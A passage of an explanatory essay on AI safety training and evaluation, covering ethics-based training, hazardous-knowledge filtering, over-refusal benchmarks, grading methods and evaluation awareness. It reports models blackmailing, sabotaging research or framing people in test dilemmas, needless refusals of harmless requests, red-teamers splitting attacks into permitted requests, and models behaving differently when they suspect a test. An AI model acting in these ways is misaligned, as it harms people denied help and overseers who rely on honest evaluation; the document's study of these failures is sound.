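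Teaching a model the reasons for a rule may work better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model acts as an agent and could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the training, it misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model did the right thing reduced this only to 15%. Training on replies that also explained the ethics of the choice reduced it to about 3%, and almost three times as much of this training reduced it to about 1%.

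They matched that 1% with a much smaller, different set of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These conversations were nothing like the tests, so the model must have learned something fairly general. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour occurred because the model took the test for the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters in its training data tend to do. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, a story can weaken safety training by giving the model a different part to play, even if it doesn't hide the user's intent. A model writing as the master smith might then be more willing to explain the restricted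 device than one writing as itself. That is also an inference, because the tests measured a model's own actions, not the technical detail it gave to writers.

The same researchers trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs, which reduced the blackmail rate in one test from 65% to 19%. They also varied the settings of ordinary safety training, for example by adding background instructions meant to make a harmful request seem acceptable. Models then improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas. For technical designs, the equivalent would be to put the same request into many frames and teach the model why the answer stays the same.

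Other evidence is less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early experiments in which models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did not act substantially differently in realistic conversations and agent tasks from models trained on documents about badly behaved ones. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, so the results may depend heavily on the content of the documents or the rest of the training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes combining three methods: training a model on documents about a constitution, then on answers that follow it, and finally by reinforcement learning with another model checking each answer.

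Lindsey, writing on behalf of an Anthropic research team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), said that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results from May, which showed that some training generalises much better than the rest. So a developer whose model handles novels well shouldn't assume that it will handle an unfamiliar frame equally well.

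### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material. If this worked, a persuasive frame would matter less, because the model would have no procedure to give. The approach is most attractive for models with downloadable weights, because anyone who has the weights can run the model without a classifier and can usually undo its refusals with a little retraining.

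In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small models from scratch after filtering their training text for biology related to weapons. A search for suspicious keywords flagged about 8% of documents. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded them all. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents used in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

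O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models had to rate each possible answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects didn't decline. They also resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards could withstand. The researchers concede that this much retraining takes little computing for a determined attacker, and expect that finding good training material would be the greater obstacle.

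The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this didn't clearly improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores. Filtering had a serious weakness, because a filtered model answered well when given a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous topic, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards held up when a model was both retrained and given such passages.

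O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise facts found in few documents but does little against general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. By that reasoning, filtering could remove a dangerous fact from a novel but wouldn't stop a model from complying whenever somebody asks for a story. The experiments used small models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well filtering would work on a leading model.

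In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried something similar on a much larger scale. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says the company removed security-related material from two later stages of training but kept general programming tasks. Moonshot then used its own test of exploiting real software flaws to compare the released model with a version trained on everything. The released model solved 81% of the tasks and the other version solved 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

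The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot's stated aim was modest: *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot seems to have achieved this, since *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found the new model level with an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. But anyone can now download a model with that much skill.

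### Rebuilding what is missing

Several differences between the two projects could explain the gap between their results. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the training text from the beginning and mainly tested whether models knew certain facts. Moonshot started with a model that had already learned a great deal and tested whether it could carry out a task. Its test also supplied the software's source code and a hint, much like the supplied passages that made filtering ineffective in *Deep Ignorance*. A good programmer can also work out a lot about breaking into software from knowing how software works.

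That last possibility is the main difficulty with removing knowledge from a model that is good at combining facts. If a developer deleted every document about steam engines, the training data would still include the facts that boiling water makes steam, that Roman pumps had pistons, and that air exerts pressure. A capable model could probably combine these facts and invent the engine for the novelist. To prevent this, the developer would have to delete so much about pumps and physics that the model would be useless to engineers.

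Filtering training documents one at a time repeats the mistake of the part-to-whole argument, because it keeps documents that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. Filtering is more useful when a device depends on a fact that appears in few places and is hard to deduce, such as the result of a difficult experiment. A model that lacks the fact may still guess it, but the guess will be untested. This protection will probably weaken as models get better at reasoning and searching.

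O'Brien and colleagues offer one reason not to worry much about supplied information, which is that a user who can find a passage with a search tool could read it without the model. This version of the "already on the internet" argument doesn't hold when the user supplies ten passages and needs help seeing how they fit together.

Removing knowledge from a model also affects honest users, including scientists who need it for their work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep such material in a separate database that only trusted users' models can consult. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related method that confines dual-use knowledge to particular parts of a model, which a developer can switch on or off. Either method would work with the verification programmes described earlier, though novelists would again have trouble qualifying.

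Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may also make it worse at judging requests. To notice that a series of harmless questions about a Roman workshop is leading towards the restricted device, a model has to know roughly what the device is and what goes into it. A model without that knowledge might help refine a dangerous part and not recognise it. A separate classifier trained on the missing material could still flag the conversation, but only on a service that the developer runs, since people who download a model can leave the classifier out.

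## Testing whether models judge these requests well

A developer that has trained a model to help with the steam engine and hold back on the restricted device still has to check that the training worked. The test should include both requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the restricted device alone, and a model that answers everything would get one on the steam engine alone. The developer has to measure wrong refusals and wrong answers on the same version of the model, since a change that reduces one often increases the other. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its programming tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

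Results that measure only how well a model resists misuse are easy to misread. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker that tried to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It obtained useful information for only two, both dual-use. That is a good result for security, but an honest person might have asked some of the other 98 dual-use questions, and the test doesn't measure how much help that person would have missed.

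### How many questions are enough

A test samples a model's behaviour, so its score is partly luck. If a model refuses a share *p* of *n* harmless questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model refuses 5 of 100 questions, the margin of error on its refusal rate is about 4.3 percentage points, so it may be no worse than a model that refuses 2. With 1,000 questions and the same refusal rate, the margin falls to about 1.4 points. The usual formula gives a margin of zero when a model refuses nothing, but a model that refuses none of 300 questions could still have a true refusal rate of 1%.

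Published comparisons can depend on very few prompts. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports that a small model refused 1.33% of 913 harmless prompts and a modified version refused 1.86%, or about 12 prompts against 17. Even if the modified version refused the same 12 and five more, there is about a one in 16 chance that all five disagreements would be refusals by the same model by chance alone.

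Asking each question once adds more noise, because a model can answer a request and refuse the same request a minute later. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave each of 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models, then repeated every refused prompt outside the harmful set four times. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts got a mixture of refusals and other replies. These prompts are probably close to the model's threshold for refusing, so they are among the most informative in a test and also the least stable.

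### Paired prompts

Paired prompts are two requests that differ in one respect, so any difference between the replies probably comes from that change. One kind of pair changes the substance but keeps the wording nearly the same. In the novelist's two messages about the Roman workshop, for example, only the name of the device changes. A good model gives a full answer about the steam engine and a partial one about the restricted device, while a model that reacts to words like "pressure" and "workshop" treats both requests alike.

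Scoring each pair as a unit exposes crude strategies. A model that refuses everything gets half of the individual prompts right but none of the pairs. A model that chooses at random whether to refuse also gets half of the prompts right on average, but only a quarter of the pairs.

The other kind of pair keeps the substance and changes the frame. A tester could ask how Roman smiths might have built a steam engine, first as a plain question and then for a novel in which Hadrian pays for the work. The tone may differ, but the engineering should be equally complete. If the model answers the plain question and refuses the novelist, the story caused the refusal. A harmless pair can reveal only this error. To test whether a story makes a model give away too much, a tester needs to request content that the model should withhold.

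Testers can also keep the topic and change the level of detail. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models complied with 263 of the rewritten requests every time. This fits the distinction between principle and procedure described earlier, and suggests that an alarming topic was rarely the whole reason for a refusal. The result doesn't show whether the original refusals were right.

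*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) varies the task instead. Each prompt combines a text with one of five tasks, such as translating it, rephrasing it or judging its emotional tone. The paper counts any refusal of a harmless task as over-refusal, however sensitive the text is. This would partly conflict with OpenAI's rules, which allow only limited reworking of dangerous text. The test's results therefore depend on a policy about which refusals are mistakes, and a developer with a different policy can score badly while following its own rules.

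### From trigger words to harder questions

Early test sets checked whether models reacted to alarming words in safe requests. *XSTest* (2023) found that several leading models refused such requests because they were too sensitive to certain words and phrases. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the typical example of a model that refuses to explain how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. *XSTest* also showed that a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation, could change this behaviour, but not consistently enough to guarantee safety without over-refusal.

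Two more sets, OR-Bench and CoCoNot, followed in 2024. *FalseReject* (2025) presented about 16,000 requests in 44 categories that seem harmful but are not. Several AI agents wrote them, working against one another to make the requests varied and difficult. The researchers tested 29 models and found that over-refusal was still common.

In Jordan's August 2026 results, the six models refused almost nothing in XSTest and CoCoNot, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of the FalseReject requests. A developer could therefore truthfully report either excellent or poor calibration by choosing which set to use. The FalseReject figures may overstate how often models refuse by mistake, because AI agents wrote the requests to look as harmful as possible and some may really be borderline.

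Newer test sets measure both errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a bilingual successor to the 2025 test FORTRESS, has 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety, including weapons, terrorism and financial crime. Each task pairs a harmful request with a harmless one that uses similar keywords. The researchers also vary the language (English or Korean) and the setting (American or Korean) to separate their effects. Of these designs, changing the country is the closest to moving a request into an imagined world, although it doesn't change the physics or technology.

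*AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that listen to audio. Every model refused some harmless requests, and the average rate reached 66.2% for Gemini 2.5, compared with 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. Adding a written description of the background reduced over-refusal in all the models. *AOR-Bench* also combines both errors into one score, and three models scored below 50 out of 100. These are not the newest models, but the results suggest that a low refusal rate on familiar written questions may not hold for other kinds of request.

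None of these tests focuses on alternate-history requests for technical designs, though one that does may exist elsewhere. A good score on them is only indirect evidence of how a model would handle the Roman workshop. A model can learn that killing a video game character is harmless without learning to recognise a working design inside a novel. The usual pairs also contrast a harmful request with a clearly harmless one, so they leave out the hard requests in between.

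### Scores in recent system cards

Anthropic tests its models on single requests in seven languages and 16 areas of its usage policy. The table shows the share of harmful requests where the reply helped with the harm, and the share of harmless but sensitive requests that the model refused. "API" means the model without a system prompt. "Claude.ai" means the model with the instructions Anthropic uses in its chat service.

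| Model | Harmful, helped (API) | Harmful, helped (Claude.ai) | Harmless, refused (API) | Harmless, refused (Claude.ai) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Adding the chat service's instructions to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic has since followed with Fable 5.2, cut the model's rate of harmful answers to less than a tenth of the original, but also led it to refuse about 34 in every 10,000 harmless requests. The harmless requests in this test are clearly harmless, so a refusal rate near zero shows only that the model handles easy cases well.

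Anthropic also ran these tests without the classifiers that guard the public service, so the finding that Fable 5.1 refuses 0% of harmless requests describes only the model. On the public service, a biologist's harmless question can still be sent to a weaker model. To avoid confusing the two, Jordan recorded blocks by a company's classifiers separately from refusals by the model.

Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made far more errors of both kinds on SecureBio's biology questions than Anthropic's models made here, but SecureBio's test covers a single difficult subject, and its results also reflect OpenAI's safeguards. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the models unless they all answer the same questions under the same conditions.

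Anthropic's experts also read transcripts, and their comments are more informative about framing than the percentages are. They found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request seem legitimate. For instance, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user called the request an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and roleplay in Opus 5. The reviewers found these problems in only some of their testing, and the chat service's instructions reduced them. The findings are evidence that framing still affects Anthropic's models, but they don't show how often a story would lead a model to provide a dangerous procedure, because speaking as an extremist is different from supplying a design.

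### Grading the replies

The simplest way to grade a reply is to look for stock phrases such as "I cannot". *Dialectics of Alignment* uses a more flexible version that compares the opening of a reply with a list of typical refusals and counts a close match as a refusal. This method is easy to run and repeat, but it ignores the rest of the reply, which may be the useful part.

A model can also refuse without using a stock phrase. XSTest reports that one version of Llama 2 called "how to blow up a balloon" a meaningless question and didn't answer it. A reader would call that a refusal, but a search for "I cannot" could miss it.

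A classifier trained to detect harmful content is a poor test for over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a refusal to answer a harmless question is itself safe text, so the classifier marks it as safe and misses the mistake. In tests on several versions of the Gemma model, the classifier usually found less over-refusal than phrase matching did in the versions with further training.

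AI graders can read the whole reply. OR-Bench's grading instructions, which *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reuses, have three classes: a direct answer, a direct refusal, and an indirect refusal that offers alternatives without answering. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale, from 1 for a direct answer to 5 for a reply that scolds the user, ends the conversation or refuses even safe related requests.

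The table shows how three replies to the novelist would probably fare under each method.

| Reply | Stock phrases | OR-Bench classes | Five-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete steam engine design | Not a refusal | Direct answer | 1 |
| Two friendly but vague paragraphs on Roman craftsmanship, when the novelist asked for the engine | Not a refusal | No class fits well | 2 |
| "I can't explain how the device is built", then an excellent scene about the restricted device | Refusal | Direct or indirect refusal | 2 |

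The vague paragraphs are useless, and the scene is about as good as a reply to that request can be. Phrase matching ranks them in the wrong order. The five-level scale gives them the same score, because level 2 covers both replies that omit key details and replies that decline the exact request but offer a useful safe alternative. A grader has to know whether the request was harmless and what the user needed it for to tell them apart. The human evaluators in *Refuse without Refusal* came closer to this distinction when they counted withholding the core information as a refusal.

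Counting refusals also misses replies that refuse but still reveal too much. Anthropic examined Fable 5.1's harmful answers and found that the model tended to decline the explicit request and then give related practical detail, especially on questions about illegal drugs. Many of these replies discouraged drug use, and Anthropic says it grades this test conservatively. In July 2026, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5's answers were also sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable when the aim was to reduce harm. The equivalent for a design request would be a reply that declines to describe the device but then gives useful detail about its most difficult part.

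A rubric addresses this by listing specific things to look for. Each harmful task in ROK-FORTRESS has one to seven yes-or-no items, about six on average. For a steam engine, the grader might check whether the reply explains how to make the cylinder round and how to release excess pressure. The grader judges the technical content even if the reply opens with an apology.

However, rubrics work less well for recombination. If a tester adds up the yes answers, a reply that supplies one crucial connection can score lower than a reply with three facts from an encyclopedia. A rubric written for one design may also miss a different design that works just as well. If the Roman smiths switch to an engine that avoids high pressure, for example, the grader learns little from checking how they strengthened the boiler.

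### How far graders agree

Jordan had two AI graders judge each reply, both from companies other than the one whose model he was testing. The graders saw only the request and the reply, and he counted a reply as compliant only if both graders did. To check them, he labelled 100 replies himself without seeing their verdicts. He agreed with the graders on 91.0% of the replies where they agreed with each other. That is reassuring for clear cases, but the figure excludes replies on which the graders disagreed, and the labels came from one researcher rather than an expert panel.

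Agreement was less consistent on a question closer to separating a request's hypothetical frame from its substance. Jordan had AI models judge whether a fully cooperative answer to a request would provide something usable, such as a procedure, or only an explanation or opinion. Two OpenAI models agreed on 92.0% of 2,490 prompts. An Anthropic model and an OpenAI model agreed on only 75.9% of 399 cases in which the tested model had sometimes refused and sometimes not. The change in graders or the change in prompts could explain the drop, but agreement on a general set of prompts doesn't guarantee agreement on contested ones.

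These checks measure whether a reply complied or what kind of content a request called for, not whether a design would work. An AI grader might accept a confident description of a boiler that an engineer would expect to burst, and the test would then record dangerous help where there was little. It might also overlook a short correction that an engineer would recognise as what the design needed to work. Human uplift trials come closer to measuring the real effect, but they are far too slow to run on thousands of prompts.

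### Why a good score may not last

Once a test is public, its questions can enter the text that developers use for training, and a model may then do well because it has seen those questions or many like them. FalseReject includes training sets as well as test questions, and it reports that training on those sets greatly reduced needless refusals in models that don't reason before answering. This training is useful, but a good FalseReject score from a model that has had it is weaker evidence that the model will handle unfamiliar requests well. The near-perfect results on XSTest could reflect better judgment, familiarity with its questions, or both.

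Most over-refusal tests also consist of isolated questions, while a novelist may talk to a model for a week. Jordan asked nine models for harmless but contentious opinions about institutions. All nine became less willing to give their opinion, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points, when they had first answered a neutral factual question on the same topic. In Anthropic's longer tests, where an AI plays a user who gradually steers the conversation towards harm, reviewers saw Mythos 5.1 sometimes relax a limit it had already set. A single-question score can therefore overstate or understate how willing a model will be to answer in a long conversation.

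Graders who judge replies one at a time can miss harm that comes from combining them. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help reproduce known software attacks. It reported 11 possible failures. In ten of them, the testers had split the task into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, and in four of those they produced a working attack. Fable 5.1 may have added little, since the testers needed a weaker model for the critical steps and a lot of manual work. Still, a grader who read any one of Fable 5.1's answers on its own would probably have passed it.

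Models can also notice that they are being tested. Joe O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do or behave more safely than it would in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Those evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so the figure can't simply be applied to questions about Roman engines. But a request for a restricted device in an elaborate imaginary empire may look like something a tester would write.

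It matters less whether a model suspects it is being tested if it behaves the same way regardless, which is what Anthropic's constitution calls for from Claude. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) examined what the company has published about this. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. It found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

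To interpret a score, evaluators need to know how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. If it becomes more cautious, it will seem to refuse novelists too often, and its real answers could give away more dangerous detail than the test suggests. If it recognises a familiar over-refusal question and answers readily to look helpful, it could refuse novelists more often in real use than its score predicts.
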